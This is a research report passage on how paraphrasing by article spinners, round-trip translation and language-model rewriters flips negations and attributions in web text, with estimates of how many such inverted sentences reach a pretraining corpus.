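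A much larger set of hand-checked translations comes from the 2021 WMT task on critical errors. Specia and colleagues started with about 10,000 English comments and had translators check machine translations of them into four languages. The share with at least one critical error was 9% for Japanese, 16% for Chinese, 17% for Czech and 28% for German. These percentages are a poor estimate of flip rates.

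The comments came from Wikipedia discussions, many of them from a collection made for research on toxic language. Insults, slang, misspellings and usernames are hard to translate, and an insult that becomes milder or harsher counts as a critical error. The published label also pools the five WMT categories, so a lost negation gets the same label as a wrong date or a garbled username. One multilingual model produced all the translations, which cover only the first half of a round trip.

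The ranking of languages is suspicious too. German is usually easier than Japanese for a system that starts from English, yet it has three times the share of errors. The translators for the two languages may have had different ideas of which errors were critical. *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation* (Al Sharou and Specia, 2022) reports that agreement between the translators in the 2021 task was low.

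Al Sharou and Specia repeated the exercise with 100 of the English comments, many chosen because they looked hard to translate. They translated the comments into Chinese, Italian and Arabic with Google Translate, Bing and Systran, and asked three translators per language to mark the results. The translators agreed fairly well on whether a sentence had a critical error (average kappa of 0.71 to 0.83), but less on the category (0.42 to 0.62). For the category that covers negation and reversed sentiment, kappa was never above zero, which suggests that no two translators gave that label to the same sentence. The translators labelled only the first critical error in each sentence, so a reversal that came second would be missing. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that flips make up a large part of the pooled errors.

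The WMT material is more useful for examples of polarity flips, which the negation counts leave out unless the source also contains a negation. In her instructions to the translators, Specia gives the example of advice to throw a product "in your garbage" being translated as advice to throw it "in your basket", which turns a warning into a recommendation although the original has no "not". Saadany (2021) lists three causes of reversed sentiment in machine translation: missed negation markers, dialect expressions and contronyms, which are words with two opposite meanings, like the English "sanction". The problem is worst for online text in languages with little training data. None of these sources gives a rate, so the share of sentences that a round trip inverts without changing a negation is unknown.

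### Older and newer translation systems

Websites have published machine translations for as long as Common Crawl has collected pages, and the systems have changed completely in that time. Fancellu and Webber studied a statistical system that the University of Edinburgh had entered in a 2012 evaluation. It built translations from a table of phrase rules extracted from bilingual text. They traced the deleted cues to rules with a negation on the Chinese side and none on the English side. They thought the system had learned these rules from sentence pairs in which only the Chinese was negative, and Tang and colleagues suspected the same of their neural systems. In the news sample, all the deleted cues were fused with or closely tied to another word, as in the Chinese for "not few", meaning "many".

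In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) tested six open language models as part of a study of how such models represent negation. The models have 1 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The main translation test used 216 sentences in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. Another model had added a "not" to each sentence or removed one. A judge model, GPT-5.6-Terra, decided whether the main clause of each translation was negated or affirmative. All six models preserved the negation or affirmation at least 97% of the time when translating from English and at least 93% of the time when translating into English. They did slightly worse on negated sentences than on affirmative ones.

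Errors accumulate over a round trip, even at the accuracy Nguyen and colleagues call near-perfect. A model at the bottom of both ranges would damage 1 − 0.97 × 0.93, or 9.8%, of the sentences, about the same as the older neural systems did through German. Most of the models presumably do better. The judge also counted a translation as a failure if the main clause was missing or its negation was ambiguous, so some of the 9.8% would not be inversions. But the sentences were easier than ordinary text, because Nguyen and colleagues left out words like "never", negative affixes like "un-" and "-less", and verbs like "think" that make the scope of the negation unclear.

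They also ran a simpler test on short invented sentences, such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight". The six models together kept an explicit negation in 596 of 600 translations from English to Vietnamese and in 590 of 600 from Vietnamese to English. At those rates, a round trip would lose 2.3% of negations. The true loss may be lower, because the automatic check accepted only explicit negation words. Nguyen and colleagues read 49 Chinese-to-English translations that had failed the same check, and 44 of them expressed the negation in another way, for example with "unclear" for "not clear".

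Chinese to English is the one direction for which there are figures from all three generations.

| System | Text | Negations lost |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical, 2012 | News | 4 of 66 (6%) |
| Statistical, 2012 | TED talks | 7 of 69 (10%) |
| Neural, trained on 2017 data | Bilingual collection | 23 of 563 (4.1%) |
| Six open language models, tested in 2026 | Short invented sentences | At most 5 of 600 (0.8%) |

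The text in the last row is easier, which explains some of the improvement. But the fall in the flip rate is large, and it agrees with the steady gains that Tang and colleagues saw from one neural design to the next. This is enough to conclude that the rate depends on when a page was translated. Old pages keep their errors even as translation improves, so a single rate for all round-trip text in a pretraining corpus would be wrong for most of it. Estimating the total number of flips requires knowing how many pages were translated in each period.

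The rate of readable inversions may have peaked with the early neural systems rather than in the oldest pages, though no study has compared the generations of systems on the same text. An inversion has to be readable, and the 2012 system often produced sentences that weren't. It translated the negated event fully correctly in only 34 of 66 cases in the news sample and 48 of 69 in the talks. Neural systems produce much more fluent text, so a larger share of their lost negations would end up in sentences that a reader could believe.

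### Who said it and who did it

There is much less evidence on attribution flips, and it comes mainly from counts made for another purpose. Besides cues and events, Fancellu and Webber tracked "fillers", the other parts of a negated clause, such as its subject and object. In the news sample, 8 of 98 fillers stayed in their clause but changed roles, and another 21 moved out of it. In the talks, 2 of 103 changed roles and 13 moved out. Some of these fillers would have been times and places, so the counts give only an upper limit on how often the doer and the receiver of an action were swapped.

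One of their examples does shift the blame to the speaker. In the Chinese source, the speaker says that a man never showed any bias against him for complaining. In the translation, the speaker says "i have bias against china". The rest of the sentence is garbled enough to make a reader suspicious, but that clause is clear.

Chinese can leave out a subject that English requires, so the return translation has to supply one and may supply the wrong one. Fancellu and Webber found a subjectless Chinese clause about being unable to cooperate with European allies that was translated as "they are unable". The "they" came from a learned rule that attached the stray word to the phrase "to the extent of", not from any inference about the subject. Such additions were uncommon, with two among 80 fillers in the translated news and one among 83 in the talks.

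Pronouns create a similar problem. Turkish and Finnish use one pronoun for "he" and "she", so "she said" can come back as "he said". In a report on a dispute between a man and a woman, this would credit the statement to the wrong side. Finnish therefore looks safe for negation but not for pronouns. Al Sharou and Specia recognised the gap in the WMT categories and added two more. One covers mistranslated instructions and includes changed pronouns, and the other covers any remaining critical change, such as an object that becomes the subject. But they don't report how often either kind of attribution flip occurred.

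Passive sentences should be vulnerable for the same reason as dropped subjects. "The application was rejected" doesn't name who rejected it. If translation into the middle language makes the sentence active with a vague subject, the return translation may produce "They rejected the application", and a reader will connect "they" with whoever the previous sentence mentioned. This is an inference from grammar, and none of the studies counted such cases.

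The nearest evidence on reported speech again comes from Fancellu and Webber, who found three of 66 negation cues in the news sample attached to the wrong event. In one case, a statement that people would think something did not exist became one that they did not think it existed. These mean nearly the same thing, but moving the negation in this way with "say" instead of "think" loses the finding without reversing it, so it counts as lost detail.

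A proper count of attribution flips would need its own sample of sentences that report what somebody said or did, because a sample of negated sentences would contain too few of them. The sample should include "he" and "she" in known proportions, passives with and without a named agent, and quotations that continue into a second sentence. Coders should keep the intermediate translation. If "she" is already missing there, even a better system for translating back can recover it only from the surrounding sentences, which many round-trip tools can't use because they translate one sentence at a time.

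## Counting flips made by language-model rewriting

Prompted language models now do much of the paraphrasing that spinners and round-trip translation used to do, but no one appears to have published how often they flip a text's meaning. The closest measurements come from an experiment in which models argued for an assigned position and from checks that corpus builders ran on their own rewriters. Both found many errors, but neither counted inversions separately in rewritten web text.

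### From synonym lists to prompts

A spinner keeps every word that it doesn't replace. A language model writes a new text based on the source page and an instruction, so it has to write every "not" again. It can also rephrase a sentence without the "not", merge two sentences, or add something it learned in training. This freedom makes the output fluent, but each of these changes can also alter the meaning.

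Content sites use language models for rewriting because one instruction replaces a dictionary of synonyms and, as Leong's test of newer tools showed, the output needs little cleaning. Corpus builders use them to speed up training. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of web pages and machine-written text. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rephrased pages and two thirds ordinary pages brought a model to the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than ordinary pages alone. Rephrased pages alone gave no such advantage. The rewriter was a 7-billion-parameter model, and Kang and colleagues describe the filtering of its output as light.

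### How a web page becomes part of FinePhrase

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* documents the making of FinePhrase from prompt to corpus. Its builders first compared prompts, rewriting models and source texts by training a small model on each combination and averaging its scores on 12 benchmarks. They then ran the winning recipe at scale:

1. Take a page from FineWeb, the filtered web corpus.
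2. Insert its text into one of four prompts, which ask for a mathematical word problem with a solution, a list of frequently asked questions, a table with one question and answer, or a step-by-step tutorial.
3. Have SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, write the new version.
4. Collect the output, which came to 1.35 billion texts averaging 360 tokens and took about 14,700 hours of GPU time.
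5. Mix the result with ordinary web pages for training.

The published recipe has no step that compares a rewrite with its source page. The builders audited 10,000 SmolLM2 outputs from the mathematics prompt and found that 23% contained no digits. Only 57.3% of the equations were correct, compared with 78.9% for a similar-sized Qwen 3 model. They still chose SmolLM2 because models trained on its more varied output scored higher. Choosing a rewriter by benchmark scores can therefore favour one that makes more mistakes.

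The printed samples contain mistakes that are easy to miss. The source was a page about the architect Paul Revere Williams. In the tutorial version, he became the first Black fellow of the American Institute of Architects in 1957, but in the question list he joined its "first Black Fellowship", a body that does not seem to exist.

Another sample, on devices that measure how much blood the heart pumps, may include real inversions. The tutorial version describes the CardioQ monitor, which has a probe for the oesophagus, as "minimally invasive" in one place and "non-invasive" in another. Unless the source contradicted itself, one of these is a negation flip made with a prefix. The same text also describes a competitor's device as fitting easily into the mouth. This sounds like a description of CardioQ, in which case it is an attribution flip. Confirming or ruling out either flip would require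 checking the source page.

### How often models reverse a position

Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, measured reversals directly, though in a different task. They gave a model a debate proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five positions on it, from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly". The model wrote an argument of up to 100 words for that position. In a second call, without access to the first, the same model read the argument and picked the position it expressed. They repeated this 100 times for every combination of the 112 propositions and five positions.

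The table gives the average outcome for each of the nine models. "Strengthened" means that a mild position became a strong one on the same side. "Weakened" means that a strong position became mild, or that any position became neutral.

| Model | Kept | Strengthened | Weakened | Reversed | Neutral became a position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 68.6% | 24.4% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.3% | 32.8% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 5.9% |
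| Qwen3-A3B | 54.5% | 21.6% | 6.6% | 5.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.3% | 19.1% | 2.9% | 6.9% | 3.0% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 67.3% | 12.2% | 6.2% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.0% | 24.6% | 3.1% | 9.7% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.4% | 17.4% | 9.7% | 10.3% | 11.2% |
| gemma-3n-E4B | 51.9% | 16.5% | 12.3% | 17.8% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 43.8% | 15.8% | 8.7% | 18.0% | 13.7% |

These averages include the neutral position, which has no opposite. Among arguments that started on one side, the models reversed between 0.6% (GPT-4.1) and 22.5% (GPT-3.5-turbo). Several of these models are old, but their age matters less here because corpus builders often choose small, cheap models for rewriting.

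A reversal can happen when the model writes an argument or when it reads the argument back, but only a reversal in writing resembles a rewriting error. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues asked nine people to label 100 arguments by GPT-5.4 about the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned". The model had written 20 of them to express mild agreement. For each of those 20, most readers judged that the argument disagreed with the proposition, so the reversal was already in the text. Other changes happened in the reading step, when the model read mild disagreement as strong disagreement but the human majority did not.

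That test covers only one proposition, and the model had no source text. A rewriter is given the original sentences, which should make flips rarer. The figures in the table are therefore a poor estimate of a rewriter's flip rate, and probably too high.

### Negated propositions and the word "ban"

Liu and colleagues noticed that models sometimes made mistakes when they had to argue against a proposition that already contained a negation. Reversals or misreadings also often occurred with propositions containing words such as "ban". Someone who disagrees with a ban on fireworks wants to allow them, so the writer has to combine two negatives even though the sentence contains no "not". The word "abandoned" in the proposition about AI may cause the same difficulty.

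Cautious arguments were another source of confusion, because an argument that supports a proposition but concedes points to the other side can look like opposition. These are impressions from reading the output, and Liu and colleagues did not compare reversal rates for propositions with and without words like "ban", "reject" or "oppose". Coders still have a reason to sample sentences with these words separately, because a search for "not" would miss them.

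Changing the format of the test hardly helped. GPT-4o-mini kept 57.0% of positions with the standard prompts. Reversing the order of the answer options gave 58.4%, adding three worked examples gave 57.3%, and asking the model to check its work and revise it gave 58.6%.

GPT-5.4 improved more, but not steadily. When told to check its work as an impartial reviewer would, it kept 63.7% of positions, up from 59.3%, but reversals of mild agreement rose from 7.6% to 25.2%. Letting the model reason at medium effort before answering cut these reversals to 1.0% and raised the share of positions kept to 77.5%. A corpus builder who adds "check that the meaning is unchanged" to a prompt could therefore make inversions more common even as the overall score improves. Extra reasoning might prevent this, but would make rewriting billions of pages more expensive.

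### Rewarding a rewriter for staying close to its source

Another approach is to train the rewriter instead of adjusting its prompt. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *RePro*, did this with two small models, one of 1 billion parameters and one of 4 billion. For each of about 41,000 web pages, the model wrote eight versions. A program scored them, and training made the versions that scored above the group's average more likely in future. The score had four parts:

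- **Quality**, with a weight of 3: how much better another model, DataMan, rates the rewrite than the original.
- **Similarity**, with a weight of 1: whether BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts through their vectors, reaches 0.65.
- **Structure**, with a weight of 1: whether the rewrite keeps the format, such as a list or plain paragraphs.
- **Length**, with a weight of 1: whether the rewrite is at most 1.25 times as long as the original.

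Of the three parts of the reward meant to keep the rewrite faithful, only similarity, measured by BERTScore, concerns meaning. Yu and Xiong told the model that judges structure to ignore meaning. Losing one "not" barely changes the format, length or BERTScore. Judging from the formula, a rewrite with a lost "not" would usually earn about as much as a correct one, because every BERTScore above 0.65 earns the same reward.

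The reward does restrain looser kinds of rewriting. Average BERTScore was 0.75 for the trained 4-billion-parameter model, 0.69 for the same model with only a prompt, and 0.56 when training left out the similarity reward. In one example, the source page gave five facts about the Gallipoli campaign of 1915. ReWire, a method that prompts a 70-billion-parameter model, added the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand and the resignation of Winston Churchill. The source had no start date for the campaign, but ReWire gave 19 February and a model trained without the faithfulness rewards gave 19 May. RePro's version was much closer to the source, though it also added that the Allies had made "initial advances".

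Another rewrite made a tentative answer sound certain. A job candidate had answered a programming question with "i THINK" and a short calculation. RePro's version dropped the "i THINK" and presented the answer, which is correct, as fact. The page's quality score, which Yu and Xiong used to select training text, rose from the 5th percentile to the 98th. A filter of this kind may therefore score a confident rewrite above a hedged original, although dropping the hedge can't account for the whole gain, because the rewrite also removed clutter and explained the steps.

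Yu and Xiong also came close to counting inversions. Using a sample of 30,000 pages, they sorted each source's key points into those that the rewrite supported, omitted or contradicted. RePro's rewrites supported 95% of key points, so they contradicted at most 5%. If that 5% were all contradictions, with no omissions, and errors were independent, a page with ten key points would have a 40% chance of at least one contradiction. If only a tenth of the 5% were contradictions, which is an assumed share, the chance would be 4.9%. The count would also miss polarity flips that don't contradict the source.

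### What SynPro's faithfulness rates measure

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, extended the method to rewrites that change a page's format, for which similarity scores work badly. For example, their system, SynPro, can turn a page into a question and an answer. They tested three versions of a 1-billion-parameter rewriter on 1,000 pages not used in training.

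| Rewriter | Outputs judged faithful |
|---|---|
| Prompted only | 34.8% |
| Trained without a faithfulness reward | 55.0% |
| Trained with a faithfulness reward | 96.1% |

The untrained model's outputs were unfaithful in 65.2% of cases, but not all of these are inversions. An output counts as unfaithful if its question is off topic or its answer is incorrect or unsupported by the page. Bad answers account for 57.0% of outputs and off-topic questions for the other 8.2%. Bad answers include true facts from the model's memory that the page doesn't mention, and answers that are wrong because they omit a condition. They also include inversions, but the share is unknown. The percentages are of whole outputs, so they don't give a rate per sentence.

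The 96.1% figure may also be unreliable, because the judge that gave the reward during training also scored the final outputs. The judge is a small model trained on 10,000 labels from a larger one, and it disagrees with such labels 5% of the time, which is more than the 3.9% of outputs it rejected. Training may also have taught the rewriter to make errors that the judge overlooks. An independent check showed a smaller gain. Yu and Xiong compared the names in each output with those in the source, and 76% of SynPro's outputs kept at least 80% of the names, against 62% for the untrained model. Because this check only compares names, it can't detect outputs that swap their roles.

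Faithfulness also seems to improve the training data. A test model averaged 50.3% on nine benchmarks with the full SynPro method and 48.5% when Yu and Xiong left out the faithfulness reward. They changed only the reward, so their result is better evidence about whether accuracy matters than the apparently conflicting one from FinePhrase, where the rewriter with worse arithmetic produced the better training data. FinePhrase compared different models, whose output also differed in variety. The SynPro result doesn't, however, separate the effect of inversions from that of other unfaithful output.

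### Misattribution on rewritten news sites

News articles attribute many of their claims to specific sources, so attribution flips should do the most harm there. The best-known case is BNN Breaking, a news site that presented itself as the work of experienced journalists around the world. Former employees told Kashmir Hill and Tiffany Hsu of The New York Times that staff used an AI tool to paraphrase other outlets' articles for the site to publish (*It Looked Like a Reliable News Site. It Was an A.I. Chop Shop*, 2024).

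One BNN story reported that an unnamed Irish broadcaster was facing trial over alleged sexual misconduct. The site illustrated it with a photograph of a well-known radio host who had nothing to do with the case, and MSN also carried the story. This had the effect of an attribution flip because it linked the accusation to the wrong man. But the error was in the picture, so comparing the text with its source would not have revealed it. The page's text would have carried the false link into a corpus only if a caption or image description named the radio host.

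There seems to be no published count of attribution errors on such sites. A single case shows that they happen and can hurt people, but not how often they happen. Counting them would require finding the article behind each rewrite, which is difficult when a site hides its sources or combines several. Researchers could avoid this problem by running news articles through a model themselves, as Leong did with abstracts. They would then know the source of every sentence, but they still wouldn't know which prompts the sites use.

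Rewriting for a corpus creates a less noticeable version of the same fault. Tutorials and lists of questions have little room for who said what, so the rewritten text in corpora like FinePhrase may often omit the speakers. This is an inference from the formats, and no one has measured it.

### Fluent errors are harder to count

Spinners leave odd phrases that a program can search for, and they rarely change the word "not". Language models can rewrite or drop any part of a sentence, so they could produce all three kinds of inversion. They also choose words that fit together, so the surrounding text gives a reader little reason to suspect an inversion.

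People are not very good at spotting machine paraphrase even when they look for it. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, reports that people recognised paraphrased plagiarism with 78.4% accuracy in Wikipedia text and 55.7% in scientific papers. These figures measure how well people detect paraphrasing, not changes in meaning. A reader would need to know the subject or have the source to notice a lost "not".

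The method for spinners, which pairs each rewritten sentence with its original, won't work on text that a model has reorganised. Coders could instead mark the negated claims on a source page, look for each one in the rewrite, and record whether it is kept, dropped or reversed. They would list claims that appear only in the rewrite separately, since these have no source meaning to invert. Such a count could use FineWeb and FinePhrase, which are both public.

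The choice of denominator matters more for a language model than for a spinner, which seldom removes a claim. Suppose coders track 1,000 negated claims and find that 400 have disappeared, 594 survive and 6 are reversed. The flip rate is 0.6% if measured against all the source claims, but 1% against the 600 that reached the rewrite. A model that summarises heavily would look safer on the first measure because it leaves more out. The second measure gives the share of reversed claims among those that would end up in the training data.

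## Estimating how many inversions reach a pretraining corpus

A flip rate describes a rewriter. Turning it into a number of inverted sentences in a corpus takes two more quantities: how much of the crawled web the rewriter produced, and how much of that text gets through the filters. For each kind of rewriting, the estimate is a product:

share of the corpus's sentences inverted = share of crawled text rewritten × relative survival × flip rate per sentence

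Relative survival is the share of rewritten text that the filters keep, divided by the share of all text they keep. Suppose 2% of a crawl is rewritten, and the filters keep 40% of all text but only 20% of the rewritten text. Rewritten text then makes up 1% of the corpus. If the filters kept rewritten text at the same rate as all text, it would make up 2%, however strict they were.

Few of these factors have a measured value.

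| Route | Share of the web | Relative survival | Flip rate per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article spinners | Counts from abused wikis and one article directory, 2012–2013 | Rough figure for one step | Guesswork |
| Round-trip translation | Unknown | Unknown | Calculated from hand-checked single translations |
| One-way machine translation | Partial figures from 2017–2020 crawls | Unknown | Hand-checked for negation only |
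| Language models used by websites | Measured to August 2026, but mixed with original writing and light editing | Unknown | Unknown |
| Language models used by corpus builders | In the builders' own records | The builders decide | Unknown |

### Spun pages on wikis and in an article directory

The only large counts of spun pages come from Zhang and colleagues, who searched for spam. On Fiverr, a marketplace for small jobs, they paid a seller who promised more than 15,000 "legitimate" backlinks, links meant to raise a site's search ranking. The seller sent a list of spam articles posted on wikis that anyone could edit. That gave them 797 wikis, whose recent changes they crawled every hour in December 2012. They analysed one crawl per day, or 1.23 million pages. After they dropped pages that were empty, very short, full of links or not in English, 632,966 remained.

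The DSpin program compares pages by the words missing from The Best Spinner's dictionary, because the spinner can't change those words. It treats two pages as a possible match if they share at least 75% of them, then checks the remaining words to remove chance matches and near-copies. DSpin identified 225,070 spun pages.

The spun pages are 36% of the 632,966 pages. But 205,085 of those pages were exact copies of others, and the spun pages make up just over 52% of the remaining 427,881. The higher figure is closer to what a corpus builder would face, because corpus builders also delete exact copies. Deleting them raised the spun share by a factor of about 1.5, a rough estimate of relative survival for that step, because it removed spam copied word for word and left the reworded spam. The factor would be smaller if some of the deleted pages were copies of spun pages.

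The article directory GoArticles.com had over 4.6 million user-submitted articles. Such directories generally forbid spun text, but among 1,003,317 pages posted there between January 2012 and May 2013, Zhang and colleagues identified 71,876 as spun, or about 7%.

Both counts include some pages that no program had reworded. DSpin groups pages that seem to share a source, and the source itself may be in the group. The 71,876 directory pages formed 27,141 groups, so if every group contained its original, only 44,735 pages, or 4.5%, were spun copies. Zhang and colleagues inspected pairs of pages by hand and found no unrelated pairs, but 27 of 72 wiki pairs and 14 of 85 directory pairs were mostly duplicates with a different title or footer. The counts also miss some spun pages, because DSpin can't recognise a spun page if its source and all the other copies are outside the crawl.

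Neither percentage describes the whole web. The wikis were in the sample because a spam seller had used them, and the directory attracted spammers because search engines counted its links. Both samples are in English and date from shortly after spinning peaked. A random sample from Common Crawl's archives of those years would give a much better figure. The archives are still available, so somebody could run a program like DSpin on them today.

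### Spun text in scientific papers

Research papers are the only kind of text that people continuously screen for spinning. The Problematic Paper Screener, a public website, searches a database of scientific literature for known tortured phrases. *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* reports that the screener had flagged 18,582 documents by early 2025 and that publishers had retracted about 2,900 of them. The database holds about 130 million articles, according to *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector* by Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues, so the screener had flagged roughly one in 7,000.

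The screener's page *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector*, last updated in June 2026, shows articles with either five or more tortured phrases or one obvious phrase, such as "sign to clamor". These are 3% of the articles with any match. If the percentage was the same in 2025, about 620,000 articles, or 0.5% of the database, contained at least one listed phrase.

Many of those single matches are probably legitimate uses of the phrase. The Problematic Preprint Screener's *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature* lists 6,545 search terms. The most common, "surface region" in a paper that also uses "surface area", matches 38,686 papers. "Malignant growth" in a paper that also mentions cancer matches 19,626, and a doctor could easily use both terms.

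The screener also misses papers. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) describes a close reading of 101 papers, two of which contained tortured phrases (2%, 95% confidence interval 0.2% to 7%). The screener found only nine more among the 7,375 papers from the audit's initial search. The total of eleven is 0.15% of those papers, which is below the bottom of that interval. The auditors explain that a tortured phrase is hard to anticipate until somebody has come across it. Clausse and colleagues, who compared the screener with their own detector, had checked 200 results by hand and found 48 false positives and 52 misses.

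Flagged papers have usually passed an editor, and often reviewers. Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (October 2026) reported that IOP Publishing had retracted nearly 100 conference papers over tortured phrases, including one with "savvy lattices" in place of "smart grids". Such wording can get past people who know the subject, which suggests that an automatic quality filter may well let some of it through too. Counts of flagged papers measure the use of spinners, so they don't show how many papers contain inversions.

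### How translated text gives itself away

Machine-translated pages rarely contain phrases odd enough to search for, but many have counterparts in other languages. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, used these counterparts to study 32 Common Crawl snapshots from December 2017 to February 2020. They started from ccMatrix, a collection of sentence pairs that a program had matched across languages by meaning, and merged the pairs into groups. If an English sentence matched a Spanish one and a Portuguese one, all three went into the same group. The groups contained 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

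Thompson and colleagues then scored the translations with CometQE, a model that predicts how people would rate a translation. Sentences that existed in only two languages averaged 74.5, and those in eight or more averaged 68.3. The drop appeared in all eight translation directions they tested, and sentence length didn't explain it. They concluded that machines had produced most of the translations of sentences that existed in many languages. The evidence is indirect, since nobody labelled the translations as human or machine, but it's hard to think of another reason why text in many languages would be consistently worse.

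In those snapshots, 9.4% of unique English sentences and 17.5% of unique French sentences had at least one translation. These figures include originals and human translations, so they don't measure how much of the text is machine-translated. The matching program also rates machine translations about 3% closer to the source than human ones, which biases the collection towards machine translation.

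The sentences found in many languages also come from poorer sources. Linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic. "Conversation and opinion" accounted for 22.5% of the sentences in two languages and 40.1% of those in eight or more. Thompson and colleagues looked up 100 of the latter and traced most of them to articles that took little expertise to write, such as one giving six tips for new boat owners. They saw no signs that anyone had translated these articles into English. They think websites produce cheap English articles to earn advertising money, then machine-translate them into many languages to earn more.

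This is fairly good news for an English corpus, because many of the 9.4% are probably originals, not machine translations. The errors are in the other languages. Translated sentences in the ten languages with the least text existed in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 for the ten languages with the most. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large part of all web text in the smaller languages. They also cite a remark from the team behind ParaCrawl, a corpus of translated sentence pairs collected from the web. The team said that in small languages supported by popular translation systems, simple rules that filter out the output of common translation plug-ins remove most of the pairs they collect.

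All of this concerns one-way translation. A site that paraphrases by round-trip translation has no reason to publish the intermediate translation, so matching across languages can't find the page unless somebody later translates it. The share of round-trip text on the web therefore remains unknown. One-way translation passes text through the system only once, so its error rate for negations is roughly half that of a round trip. But there is evidently so much of it that it may well contribute more inversions to a multilingual corpus than deliberate paraphrasing does.

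Thompson and colleagues didn't follow these sentences through any corpus builder's filters. They did find that English sentences were easier for GPT-2, an early language model, to predict the more languages they existed in. This suggests that filters that favour predictable text would tend to keep this material, including the cheaply produced articles.

### Machine-written pages in 2026

Language models have added a much larger body of text since then. The most careful estimate, from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), is that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. It is based on a sample of 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

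AI detectors make mistakes in both directions, so the share of pages they flag is not the share that AI wrote. With a single detector, the usual correction is

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this idea. They ran one detector on every page and a second on pages with English text. They estimated the false alarm rates from pages crawled before 2022, which language models are very unlikely to have written, and the detection rates from collections of text known to be machine-written. The correction is less reliable outside English, because their main detector caught only 36% of the machine-written text in the non-English test collection, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages that no test set covered.

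Other surveys give very different numbers. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) flagged 10% of 10,000 English pages from July 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, the marketing firm Graphite put the share at 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026, but it counted only newly published English articles.

| Estimate by | Pages counted | Share with AI text |
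|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, at least 500 characters | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only | 32.8% |
| Visokay and colleagues | No English | 17.0% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, published after ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
| Graphite | New English articles | 49.9% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of pages. A crawl contains many old pages that no language model could have written, so the share of machine-written pages is always higher among new pages. The figure for pages published after ChatGPT's release comes from a smaller sample than the others because, according to the Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10% to 15% of the pages had a publication date in their code.

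The gap between 10% and 32.8% for English pages is harder to explain, since both teams used the same detector, Open Pangram. Bestvater and colleagues didn't correct for errors, but doing so would only raise their figure from 10% to 12.6%, assuming a false alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 72.5%, which is about what Visokay and colleagues found for fully machine-written English. The two teams probably set the detector differently. On pages from before ChatGPT's release, it flagged about 1% of .com pages for Bestvater and colleagues and 4.5% of English-only pages for Visokay and colleagues. A more sensitive setting picks up lighter editing, which Visokay and colleagues meant to include.

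None of these surveys separates paraphrase from other uses of AI, which is their main weakness for counting inversions. They count a shop's page that a chatbot corrected for grammar the same as a news article that a content farm rewrote with AI. The surveys also leave out older methods such as spinning and machine translation. Visokay and colleagues treat any page produced that way and crawled before 2022 as containing no AI text.

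Corpus builders know how much rewritten text they add themselves, so they don't need a survey to estimate it. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, the mixture that trained fastest had rephrased pages as a third of its text. That share is larger than any plausible estimate for spinning, and builders of such a corpus could measure its flip rate directly because they have every source page.

### A worked example

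Take a corpus of 10 trillion tokens and assume that 1% of it is rewritten text. This is the share after filtering, so it already includes relative survival. Assume also that a sentence has 20 tokens and that the rewriter inverts 1.4% of sentences. The calculation then has four steps:

1. 1% of 10 trillion tokens is 100 billion tokens of rewritten text.
2. At 20 tokens each, that is 5 billion sentences.
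3. 1.4% of 5 billion is 70 million inverted sentences.
4. The whole corpus has 500 billion sentences, so the inverted ones make up 0.014%, or about one in 7,000.

The 1% is a guess. The 1.4% is the share of sentences that a round trip through German would damage if 15% of sentences contain a negation and the trip damages 9.3% of those. It covers only damaged negations, some of which aren't inversions.

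The next table changes the assumptions by a factor of ten.

| Assumption changed | Inverted sentences | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 million | 0.014% |
| 0.1% of the corpus is rewritten | 7 million | 0.0014% |
| 10% of the corpus is rewritten | 700 million | 0.14% |
| Flip rate of 0.14% | 7 million | 0.0014% |
| Flip rate of 14% | 700 million | 0.14% |
| Both ten times lower | 700,000 | 0.00014% |
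| Both ten times higher | 7 billion | 1.4% |
| Corpus of 1 trillion tokens | 7 million | 0.014% |
| Corpus of 100 trillion tokens | 700 million | 0.014% |

A tenfold change in relative survival has the same effect as a tenfold change in the rewritten share. Sentence length matters much less. With 15 tokens per sentence the count rises to 93 million, and with 30 it falls to 47 million, but the percentage stays the same.

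A corpus could realistically contain 10% rewritten text, since some builders deliberately add far more. But a flip rate of 14% across all sentences is unrealistically high, because even translating text into Chinese and back damages only about 14% of the negated sentences. The bottom-right corner of the range, where more than one sentence in a hundred is inverted, would require a rewriter far worse than any whose output researchers have checked.

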